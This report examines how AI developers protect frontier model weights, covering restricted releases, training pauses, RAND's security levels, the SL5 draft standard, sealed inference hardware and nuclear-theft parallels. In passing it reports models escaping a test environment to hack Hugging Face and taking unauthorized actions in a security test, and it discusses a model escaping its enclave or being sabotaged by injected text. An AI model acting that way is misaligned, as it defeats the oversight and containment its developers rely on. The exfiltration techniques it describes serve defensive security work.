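In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company withheld the model mainly because of this ability, although its safety policy did not require it to. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since February 24, after a 24-hour review of its behavior.

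Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organizations with access. They could reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a short customer list did not mean that the weights were kept in one guarded place. The short list did reduce the number of accounts that could be used to attack the service, and probably the number of copies of the weights needed to run it.

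The restriction was meant to keep dangerous abilities from users, not to prevent theft of the weights. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes with approval a statement that Anthropic's eventual goal was to offer "Mythos-class models at scale" once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. By September a public model, Claude Fable 5.1, was on sale alongside a restricted one, Claude Mythos 5.1. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from the unofficial guide mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes them as the same model with different safeguards. If they share weights, restricting Mythos doesn't shrink the access footprint, because Fable needs copies of those weights wherever it serves the public.

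Governments can impose such limits too. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks and did not want the procedure to become permanent. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one without a law to guide them. These restrictions also concerned what customers might do with the models.

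Anthropic's decision in November 2026 had more to do with theft. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights," according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). No particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei said he might extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet, so waiting to train protects them more completely than any vault, but the delay did not affect the models already in service. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*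 (Nolan, 2026), though investors might react differently to a long delay.

Some employees would go further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and found a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Their main fear was that people could no longer control the models. Isolation could therefore serve a second purpose, since barriers against theft may also stop a model from escaping. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Nor does it make the weights safe from theft. A model that runs on the company's ordinary servers for thousands of employees may have fewer copies than a public one, but it is still far less isolated than fissile material in a vault.

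### What an isolated model can still do

Supporters of isolation have to concede that a model yields very little if nobody runs it, and that it loses most of its commercial value once a competitor releases a better one. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, which was possible only because people were running it.

An isolated model could still do useful work, however. The SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month can hold about 12 billion tokens of text, far more than anyone could review. Reviewers' time would limit the useful work, so the best tasks would be those that need a lot of computing but produce a short result. Mathematics is a good example. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mills notes, and a proof could be taken off an isolated network on a disc, as could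 a drug design or a list of software flaws.

Most of what customers pay for requires a connection to the outside. A coding assistant works on the customer's own files, and an agent that books travel or searches the web constantly exchanges data with other systems. Research would also suffer. The LessWrong post *implications of the ai security gap* argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow both safety and capabilities work. A developer that fully isolated its best model would also lose much of that model's potential revenue, and would need a government or very patient investors to fund the next one.

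## The case that constant use rules out vault-style protection

Isolating a model prevents most of the uses its developer built it for, so some people in AI conclude that isolation is the wrong goal. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes some colleagues who think nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, and others who think trying would slow research too much to be worth the effort. The second group's reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to run.

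### Value at rest and value in use

A state benefits from a nuclear weapon without touching it, because deterrence only requires adversaries to believe that the weapon would work. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a store that stays shut for ten years loses almost none of it. Keeping a civilian stock like Britain's locked up also interrupts nothing.

Model weights are useful only while the model is running, when customers pay for its answers, researchers learn from experiments, or an army gets help with intelligence or logistics. The owner can store a model and restart it later, but it may be worth much less by then. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. At that rate, if GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, an equivalent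 model would cost about $5 million two years later.

A thief also has to run the weights to benefit from them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes a scenario in which training stays at roughly GPT-4's scale while the computing needed to use a model grows a hundredfold. In that scenario, anyone who stole a model and ran it as widely as today's leading models would spend far more on running it than its developer had spent on training it. But training has not stayed at that scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who wants a model for a few cyberattacks also needs far less computing than one who wants to serve the public.

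The manager of a vault can open it less often without making the plutonium inside less useful, but a developer who limits access to a model's weights by running the model less often gets less out of it.

### How much of Horowitz and Kahn's argument concerns constant use

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue more broadly against the nuclear comparison. They oppose proposals for an "IAEA for AI" and prefer to rely on technical standards and each industry's existing regulators. Only some of their reasons concern how often a model runs.

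| Claim | Their reasoning | Connection with constant use |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a general-purpose technology | The most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is weapons, while AI has uses across the whole economy | Indirect: the more uses a model has, the more a restriction costs |
| AI has no input that a few states can withhold | Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which smugglers move and competitors may learn to make | None |
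| AI's strategic value is a matter of degree | Even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, while an AI system is worth only as much as its performance | Indirect: an older model loses value in storage |
| Companies want models to be widely available | Wide availability brings in profit, which makes it harder to stop models from spreading | Direct |

The direct point takes up one sentence of their article. That sentence covers two ways a company can make a model widely available, selling access to it and handing out the weights, but only handing out the weights spreads them.

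Horowitz and Kahn's argument is about nonproliferation, which tries to stop other countries from acquiring a technology at all. A vault has a narrower purpose, to protect one owner's stock from thieves. If no state can withhold the ingredients of AI, rivals will build their own models, but a developer can still guard the model it has. The argument does weaken one reason to guard it, because rivals gain less by stealing a model if they can soon build or download one nearly as good.

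Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reach a similar conclusion from similar premises. They point out that many firms and countries develop AI and that software is easy to pass on. Neither fact depends on how often a model runs.

### What restricted use costs a developer

The first problem is downtime. RAND's SL5 rules put security ahead of quick repairs, but a model service loses sales for as long as the affected machines are down, and its chips presumably cost as much idle as busy. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX for GPUs are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $90 million a day if the payments run evenly from May 2026. Slow repairs would waste those chips even if some of them train models instead of serving customers.

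Research suffers in less obvious ways. *implications of the ai security gap*, by a researcher at the safety organization Apollo Research, lists what strict security would mean for staff:

- They would wait for approval before running many experiments or using new tools.
- They could not export large amounts of data from an experiment, in case it revealed something about the weights. This would hit interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, especially hard.
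- They could make little use of the newest models to speed up their own work.
- They would see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues with whom to discuss ideas.

The author thinks safety research might suffer more than capabilities work, because most of it consists of testing the most powerful model available in many different ways. He still calls these drawbacks a minimal burden for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. His list is one researcher's judgment and includes no measurements.

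At least one laboratory, OpenAI, has reportedly begun vetting staff more thoroughly and controlling sensitive information more strictly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes this to a Financial Times article that cited unnamed people close to the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. According to figures released in August, OpenAI expected its new security controls to add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for the parts of training they cover, which means about 17 percent less training on a fixed number of chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts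 a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

The 20 percent goes largely to AI models that monitor other models, which is separate from restricting who can reach the weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also cut back permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Many jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. But the published figures do not show how much of the delay came from tighter access.

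Anthropic's costs are just as hard to separate. Nolan (2026) reported that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. The undeveloped features are a real cost of security, but nobody has estimated their value.

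Even a nuclear laboratory has struggled to calculate the cost of stopping work. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended operations over safety and security concerns. The laboratory put the cost at $121 million, while its government overseer, the National Nuclear Security Administration, gave an upper bound of $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit for Congress, found neither figure accurate because the laboratory had not separately recorded the hours its staff spent on the stand-down. Almost every major program suffered, though all of them recovered. The plutonium lost no value, and the whole cost came from staff being unable to do their normal work. In this respect an AI developer is more like the research programs at Los Alamos than its vaults.

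### Competitors who accept less security

A slowdown hurts a company more when its rivals keep going. Brundage argues that no company leads its closest competitor by more than a few months in building large language models, so one that slowed itself by a hypothetical 50 percent could not survive the competition. He thinks most individual measures would slow a company much less.

How long a company keeps its lead depends heavily on how much security slows it down. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that works at the same pace. If security halves the company's speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up in six months. If security slows the company by 10 percent, the lead lasts two and a half years. A theft of the weights could wipe out most of the lead at once, so a company that expected such a theft within a year would do better to accept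 a 10 percent slowdown, though perhaps not a 50 percent one.

But companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of one. In that case the theft harms users and national security, but the company loses neither money nor reputation. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore spend too little on security, even if it calculates correctly.

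The newsletter ailabwatch concludes that companies are not planning for SL5 because a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive, except perhaps for government work. It quotes escape clauses from earlier versions of three companies' safety policies. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI's remained stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind's adoption of its own measures could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor ignored the same danger, but would acknowledge the risk publicly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public commitment on security.

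Rivals also find it hard to check on one another. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web, and about two weeks later it disclosed the training pause. If outsiders can't tell whether a company's training is running, they are even less likely to know how well it guards its weights. Each company then has reason to suspect that its competitors are cutting corners on security.

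### Why Brundage rejects fatalism

Brundage accepts most of these drawbacks but still thinks companies can protect their most important weights. He would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, which an engineer can remember and pass on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because they are huge and almost nobody, including most researchers, needs to read them directly. He would reserve the strictest protection for a few models. For those, he wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better tools, since nobody will know how cheap security can become until someone tries.

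He anticipates the objection that nuclear weapons are easy to protect because they are not in constant use. He replies that planners also have to make sure the weapons will be available when needed, and that states have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on protection and availability. Klyman and Piliero mention one result, the permissive action link, which is a cryptographic lock on the weapon itself. A thief without the code would have the fissile material but could not set off the weapon.

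This reply proves less than Brundage needs. A missile on alert is ready for use but sits idle, whereas a deployed model handles requests from millions of strangers. His second example, the organizations that vouch for websites' identities, comes closer. Billions of people rely on the private keys these organizations hold, without ever having access to them. But the organizations usually keep their most valuable keys offline and take them out only occasionally, to authorize lesser keys for everyday work. A developer who did the same with model weights would have to serve users a lesser model, which gives worse answers.

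### Wide use does not have to mean wide access

Constant use forces a developer to make more copies of the weights, spread over hundreds of machines or more for a popular service. But those machines could all be in one guarded building, and customers could receive text without direct access to the machines. In a later report on algorithmic insights, RAND draws the same contrast as Brundage between weights, which a developer can gather on secured servers, and insights, which are scattered through code, documents and conversations.

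Requests to a model do not carry independent chances of theft, because they all pass through the same interface. A single request may be enough to steal the weights if the interface has a flaw that exposes them, but without such a flaw, more requests add no risk. It is therefore misleading to count each request as a separate vault opening with its own chance of theft. On that assumption, a service answering a billion requests a day would have to keep the chance below 3 in 100 trillion per request to hold the risk under 1 percent a year, which no engineer could promise. Heavy traffic matters mainly because it gives more attackers a chance to look for a flaw and makes them harder to distinguish from ordinary customers.

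Developers would lose revenue if they ran a constantly used model only rarely, but that loss does not show that limiting direct access to the weights would also be expensive. Whether anyone can build a system that serves the public without exposing the weights is a separate engineering question.

Some drawbacks would remain even with such a system. Training and some kinds of research require direct access, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that many people can reach the weights because training takes the work of many teams. In *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean expected the leading American companies to gain more from broad employee access than from tighter security until 2026.

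### Using the most sensitive models inside the developer

A developer could also keep a model running all day without offering it to the public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from several AI companies, is written mainly for this case. The task force expects that as AI nears automating AI research, a frontier model will earn more through research inside the company than through sales to customers. Researchers could use the model on a network with no outside connection, and the machines that hold the weights could sit in a more tightly isolated part of that network. The model would run constantly, but the access footprint would no longer include the public interface or the clouds that serve it.

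This arrangement also has drawbacks. Any data transfer out of the isolated part above a set rate would have to go by encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it impossible to train one model at several sites. They speculate that sites might exchange updates by disk once a day, whereas a system that updates its weights every ten minutes does so 144 times a day.

The developer would not have to give up all its outside revenue. Some people who spoke to Mills want the most capable models to stay inside the leading companies, which could offer outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. But if those products need the same model to answer customers' requests, the company has to reconnect it to the outside.

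Commercial pressure may also keep such periods short. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was planning to offer equally capable models to all customers within weeks, less than two months after it restricted Mythos Preview. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now". Such restrictions guard against misuse, so a developer has little reason to keep them once its safeguards work, even if the weights are no harder to steal than before. But even a few months of internal use would protect a model while its lead over competitors is greatest and a thief would gain the most from it.

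## The case for sealing the computers that run the weights

Some security researchers want to keep a frontier model running but seal the machines that run it, so that requests go in and answers come out while the weights stay inside. They build on RAND's observation that few uses of a model require direct access to its weights.

In the earlier vault arithmetic, isolating the asset lowers *n*, the number of times someone accesses it. Sealing the computers is meant to bring *p*, the chance of theft each time, close to zero, while leaving *n* as high as the developer likes.

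Current practice is looser. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably confine them increasingly to data centers.

### Using weights without reading them

At SL3, RAND would stop even authorized staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Staff would instead use the weights through copy-resistant interfaces. RAND describes three kinds, and a security team could choose different ones for different jobs.

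The most restrictive kind offers only a fixed list of operations that the security team has examined. A customer's text interface is the simplest example. Fine-tuning needs more than that, because the computer must run an example forward through the model, then send the error backward to work out how each weight should change. RAND suggests one operation for each direction. The forward operation accepts an input, already converted to numbers, and returns the output of the model's last layer. The backward operation accepts the error at the last layer and returns the corresponding error at the input. With these two operations, a researcher could steer the training without seeing the weights.

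It is hard to decide which operations are safe. Even an operation that returns a single weight can expose the whole model, because a program can call it once for every weight. At a million calls a second, copying a trillion weights would take less than twelve days. RAND also warns against letting engineers write their own loss function, the formula that scores the model during training, and then read the score. An engineer could write a formula that returns the value of a chosen weight as the score.

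A second kind of interface lets researchers run any code on a secure machine but limits how much data they can take out. RAND's example is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but 50 researchers working together would need only 20 months.

The third kind is a room where engineers can run any code and see any result on computers with no outside connection, while guards make sure no storage device enters or leaves. The method assumes people cannot carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to extend to many people, and expects that it may become harder to tell whether someone is carrying a digital device.

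Researchers would have to give up or rebuild some of their tools, because popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users the full weights and so fits none of the three kinds of constrained interface. RAND still expects constrained interfaces to ease the conflict between security and productivity considerably, because researchers who can do the same work without read access lose little when the developer removes it.

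Software interfaces have flaws, and a capable state will know some that the developer does not. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for every connection between the protected machines and the outside to pass through simple, specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only requests for inference or, if necessary, training.

### The network and the enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues turn these ideas into building plans and rules in their draft standard of March 2026. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

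The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any other network. It can join several sites, such as a data center and a distant office in San Francisco. Data traveling between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. All the network's machines and terminals are in "Red Zones", rooms built to the standards the US government uses for intelligence secrets. These rooms are shielded against radio signals, normally have no windows, and contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind them.

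The Weight Enclaves are inside the network and contain every system that needs direct access to the protected weights, namely those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Less sensitive models and ordinary research computers stay outside them.

| Rule | What it requires | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| One facility | Each enclave stands in one building and has no network link to other enclaves | Stealing weights as they travel between sites |
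| Approved code only | The enclave's machines refuse any program that the developer has not tested and cryptographically signed | Running a program that copies the weights |
| No interactive coding | Nobody can type commands inside the enclave and adjust them as results appear | Searching for a way out by trial and error |
| Dual authorization | Two people approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one is a custodian with the highest clearance | Theft by one corrupt employee, or through one stolen account |
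| Two people present | Two authorized people are in the room at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance has an escort | Tampering with the machines |
| Encrypted media | Any transfer above the outbound limit travels on encrypted disks or similar devices | Removing the weights quickly over a network |

Plutonium stores have several similar rules, but people enter a strong room only occasionally, while researchers work at their terminals all day. Because the terminals are also in Red Zones, a developer has to either give many researchers the highest clearance or have custodians spend much of their time escorting them.

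Requiring signed code is also not enough on its own, because an attacker who has taken over the host computer, which hands the accelerator its tasks, might combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, one approved operation might move a block of numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might send a block of memory out as the model's answer. Running the model requires both, but together they could send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and describe two possible defenses. The chip could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of those leaks data. The draft leaves open whether either defense is practical for training, inference and interpretability.

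### One experiment under these rules

Suppose a researcher wants to find out which internal calculations change when a model gives an answer that its own information suggests is wrong. She plans to ask the model 10,000 questions and record the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

An authorized person leaves her phone outside, passes through the double doors and sits down at a wired terminal in a Red Zone, with at least one other authorized person in the room. If she does not have the highest clearance, a custodian stays with her and someone logs what she does.

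Her questions come from a public collection, so they cannot go straight onto the network. The developer first receives the file in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems. Software there searches for text designed to manipulate a model, people review the files it flags, and only files that pass go further.

She writes her program outside the enclave and tries it on a smaller, less sensitive model. Code can run there without full human review if it stays in a confined environment with few privileges, so researchers can experiment fairly freely. Once the program works, she submits it to run in the enclave. The developer tests and signs it, and if the developer counts the run as a sensitive operation on the weights, two people, including a custodian, must approve it. Each accelerator checks the signature before running the code.

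If a researcher's program fails on the large model, she cannot open a session inside the enclave to look for the error, so she has to correct the program outside and submit it again. RAND suggests a waiting period of at least 24 hours at SL4 for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. If each submission of her program had to wait as long, an experiment that took ten attempts would take two working weeks. With an interactive session, she might finish in an afternoon.

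The results are also too large to leave the enclave through a link designed to hold back the weights. Suppose the model has 60 layers, each of which passes on 7,000 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. Every token then produces 840,000 bytes. If the questions and answers average 500 tokens, the whole experiment produces about 4.2 terabytes, roughly four times the size of a one-terabyte model.

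She could have the data carried out on encrypted disks, but analyzing it inside is far more practical. Thiergart and colleagues recommend having the enclave combine results or extract only the necessary part before sending anything out. If her program calculates one four-byte score per question, the output shrinks to 40 kilobytes. However, she has to know in advance which score she wants. Interpretability researchers often find what they are looking for by browsing the data, and under these rules each new look needs another approved program.

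The researcher could not copy the weights at any point in the experiment, even though the model ran for her thousands of times. The delays come mostly from checking her program and planning the output. They would be shorter if a developer could automate much of the testing or offer a library of approved programs for common experiments. A researcher who only wanted to ask the model questions could skip most of these steps, because requests and answers can cross the enclave's boundary without new code inside.

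### A network for a laboratory that automates its own research

The SL5 Network "contains no publicly accessible system components", so no customer can send it a request. It is meant mainly for a company that is close to automating its own research and uses its best model internally.

The arrangement suits AI systems doing research better than human researchers in some ways. A model inside an enclave can write an experiment as text or code, and a confined machine elsewhere on the network can run it without access to the large model's weights. To save outbound capacity, the enclave can discard the model's reasoning and send only its conclusion. If the model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token plan, sending only the plan cuts the outbound data by about 95 percent. Less capable models outside the enclave can then work out the plan's details.

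A capable model inside the enclave might try to get out, which the draft counts as a separate kind of insider threat. The measures against foreign states would help against such a model too. For example, one reason for shielding the machines' racks is that an advanced model might learn to send signals by varying the machines' electromagnetic emissions. This version of the draft has no measures specifically against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

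Data entering the sealed computers may be harder to control than data leaving them. Training data and outside documents can contain text that causes a model to sabotage research or help an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they want developers to fund research on the problem. A plutonium store is easier to protect in this respect because no text that staff bring in can affect the plutonium.

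The enclaves would also do little to protect the ideas behind a model, which researchers still know when they leave work. RAND identified 44 ways of stealing them.

A thief needs only one poorly protected copy of the weights, so the draft is suitable only for a model that the company has not yet released or never will release. A model that serves outside users needs a different kind of building.

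### Data centers that only run finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for a facility that would protect a trained model at SL5 while people use it. Training and most research would happen elsewhere, so the designers can leave out nearly everything that a general-purpose data center contains, which gives attackers fewer features to exploit.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. The system that accepts outside requests has to process whatever strangers send, so it is the part most likely to be compromised. If it is separate from the machines that hold the weights, an attacker who takes it over still has to get past an internal boundary that lets through only a few kinds of message.

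Some of the links between the parts are data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a sensor at the other, with no equipment to send data back, so no software flaw can reverse it. But users need answers, so an inference center must have at least one path in and one path out, and a diode on the outward path would carry stolen weights as readily as answers. Diodes still help because designers know exactly where data can leave and can concentrate their checks there. An intruder who has sent malicious code through the inward link also gets no reply through it, which makes the attack harder to steer.

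The third technique is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design obeys a stated rule for every possible input. Testing can cover only some inputs. RAND would use such proofs for the protocols that govern messages between the parts and for the most critical components. Proofs become much harder as a system grows, which is another reason to limit its features. They also cover only the rules that someone thought to write down. For instance, a proof that no message exceeds a certain number of bytes does not show that those bytes reveal nothing about the weights.

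RAND acknowledges three limits on the facility's usefulness:

- **Connectivity is limited.** This would hamper an assistant that searches the web, or an agent that works in a customer's own systems all day.
- **The software is fixed.** A developer could not keep improving its inference software every few weeks, as companies with large services like to do.
- **Few people may enter.** A failed chip might have to wait for an authorized technician.

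RAND therefore recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. The limits would probably matter least to an intelligence agency that wants a model to analyze its own documents. Such an agency already works on closed networks, and it may prefer a slightly outdated model to one that an adversary can steal.

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. It now considers that these centers can be built with proven technologies. The new design helps reconcile the two statements because it gives up much of the flexibility that a commercial service depends on. Proven components still have to be developed into a working building. RAND urges governments and companies to begin detailed design and prototyping, so nobody yet knows what such a center would cost or how many users it could serve.

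### Modules that compute with weights and never release them

Even in a secure data center, the weights are held in the memory of ordinary accelerators. A secure weight module would seal the device that does the arithmetic. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant unit that stores the weights, performs every calculation with them and allows only a few fixed operations from outside. It develops the sealed device that RAND called for in 2024, modeled on the hardware security modules that protect secret keys.

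Confidential computing already isolates part of an ordinary chip, but this protection depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A sealed module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. One section of its memory would hold the weights, which the owner could write only once, and a second would hold inputs, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two so that the weights could be used in calculations but never move into the second section. A separate monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations.

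The enclosure would detect attempts to open it and could respond by erasing the weights. Nuclear custodians have no equivalent defense, because they cannot destroy plutonium on demand. The owner of a model loses little by erasing one copy as long as others exist.

Gekker and colleagues break the work into several projects. Each depends on progress that engineers have not yet made:

- **The accelerator.** Existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple circuits for cryptography. A weight module would need something close to a full GPU, redesigned so that it can do nothing except run models.
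- **The enclosure.** Current standards for tamper resistance were not written with the most capable states in mind. Leading firms estimate that adequate protection will take between 18 months and four years to develop.
- **The interface.** Every answer is calculated from the weights and may reveal a little about them. The module could return less detail, hide the model's reasoning or add small random errors, but nobody has the kind of proof for AI models that cryptographers have for secret keys.
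- **Keys and checks.** A developer needs a way to confirm that a module is genuine before loading weights onto it, and someone has to hold the keys that make this possible.

A complete module is probably several years from production. Large models add to the difficulty of building one because they do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1 takes up most of the memory of eight H200s, so a module running it would have to contain several accelerators or exchange data with other modules over links that also need protection.

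Gekker and colleagues suggest that security should reduce performance by less than 10 percent. For a service with 2,224 GPUs, DeepSeek's peak in early 2025, a 10 percent loss would mean adding about 250 more to handle the same traffic. Many companies would pay for those to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if the modules let them install the model on customers' premises without trusting the customers' administrators.

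Memory that the owner can write only once suits a finished model but not reinforcement learning, which produces new weights every few minutes. A developer would therefore still need something like a Weight Enclave for training and research, and would use modules or a secure inference data center for the finished product.

The proposals agree so closely partly because some of the same people worked on them. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both RAND's 2024 report and *AI Security Priorities*, and Thiergart and colleagues thank Gekker and Omer Nevo, another author of *AI Security Priorities*, for contributing to the SL5 draft. Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. Independent reviewers examined *AI Security Priorities* with that interest in mind. Still, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups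 had reached the same design.

### Which parts exist

Most of the physical protection in the SL5 draft is established technology. Governments have built shielded rooms for decades, and companies can buy the encryption devices. The chips' own protection is weaker. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia GPUs, memory isolation still depends on a secure area in the host computer's processor, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks.

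Some companies already offer or use partial versions of a sealed system. NVIDIA has published a design for installing a model at another organization, in which the model arrives encrypted and both sides can verify the hardware and software that run it. The design is meant to let the developer keep exclusive control of the weights, which addresses the main weakness of on-premises deployment. But the machine sits in the customer's building, and chip manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Anthropic describes confidential inference as one part of its effort to secure its weights. With this method, only servers verified as trustworthy can read the encrypted data.

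| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Text-only interface for customers | In everyday use |
| Copy-resistant interfaces for researchers | Described by RAND in 2024; popular research tools do not fit them |
| Shielded rooms, double doors and network encryption devices | Available |
| Encrypted models on verified hardware | Available, but without full protection against physical attack |
| Accelerators that meet all the SL5 draft's requirements | Not available |
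| Weight Enclaves | Draft standard, with the outbound limits still to be set |
| Secure inference data centers | Proven components; detailed design still to begin |
| Secure weight modules | Proposed; several years from production |

The missing parts may arrive too late for the models that need them most. Chipmakers have to include security features before they finalize a design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask years earlier. If tamper resistance takes 18 months to four years from July 2026, it will be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, and the modules themselves will come later. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group that wrote the draft, concludes that on the current path, companies will probably not reach SL5 before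 AI can automate AI research.

Even before new chips are available, a developer can restrict its researchers to approved operations, require signed code and demand a second approval before anyone copies the weights. These steps would stop many insiders and ordinary criminals, though not the most capable states. The developer would also learn how much research slows down when almost nobody can read the weights.

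## The case for learning from nuclear plants that process material every day

Complete weight modules are still years away, so for now some people and a lot of software will keep working directly with the weights. Parts of the nuclear industry have always handled their material directly too. Before plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) reaches a vault, staff dissolve, purify, machine and weigh it, and send samples to a laboratory. Some of it seldom goes back to a vault because researchers use it in experiments.

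The usual contrast between weights and fissile material may therefore compare weights with the wrong kind of nuclear facility. A running model is more like a plant whose workers handle plutonium on every shift than a vault that staff open once a month. If such plants can protect material in constant use, a developer might be able to copy their methods, although most of the known thefts began at plants of this kind.

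### Where stolen material came from

Some nuclear plants process material in bulk, as powder, liquid or loose pieces that staff have to measure rather than count. The stolen weapons-usable material in nearly all known seizures appears to have come from these plants, according to Matthew Bunn's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017). Bunn explains that when people regularly handle powders and liquids, an insider can much more easily remove a little at a time without anyone noticing.

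The number of cases is small. Bunn's *Beyond Crises* lists 18 incidents involving plutonium or HEU that governments confirmed to the IAEA for 1993 to 2007. Three were accidental losses, and five of the other 15 involved less than a gram. Thefts that governments never confirmed bring the total to about 20 well-documented cases. None of the seizures on the list was large enough to count as Category I.

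"Nearly all" may also be a little too strong. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) found ten cases from the former Soviet Union between 1992 and 1995. In two of them, thieves took submarine fuel from naval sites in northern Russia, where the uranium was in solid fuel rods. These thefts account for 6.3 of the roughly 15.4 kilograms of HEU in the ten cases, though the naval fuel was less enriched than most of the rest. Unused material also needs guarding, since about 2 more kilograms disappeared from an institute in Sukhumi, Georgia, that had closed because of a civil war.

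Seizures also reveal only the thefts that went wrong. Most of the early thieves were employees acting alone who didn't know how to find a buyer. Many of the buyers they did find were undercover police. Potter and Sokova warn that better-organized thieves may be missing from the record.

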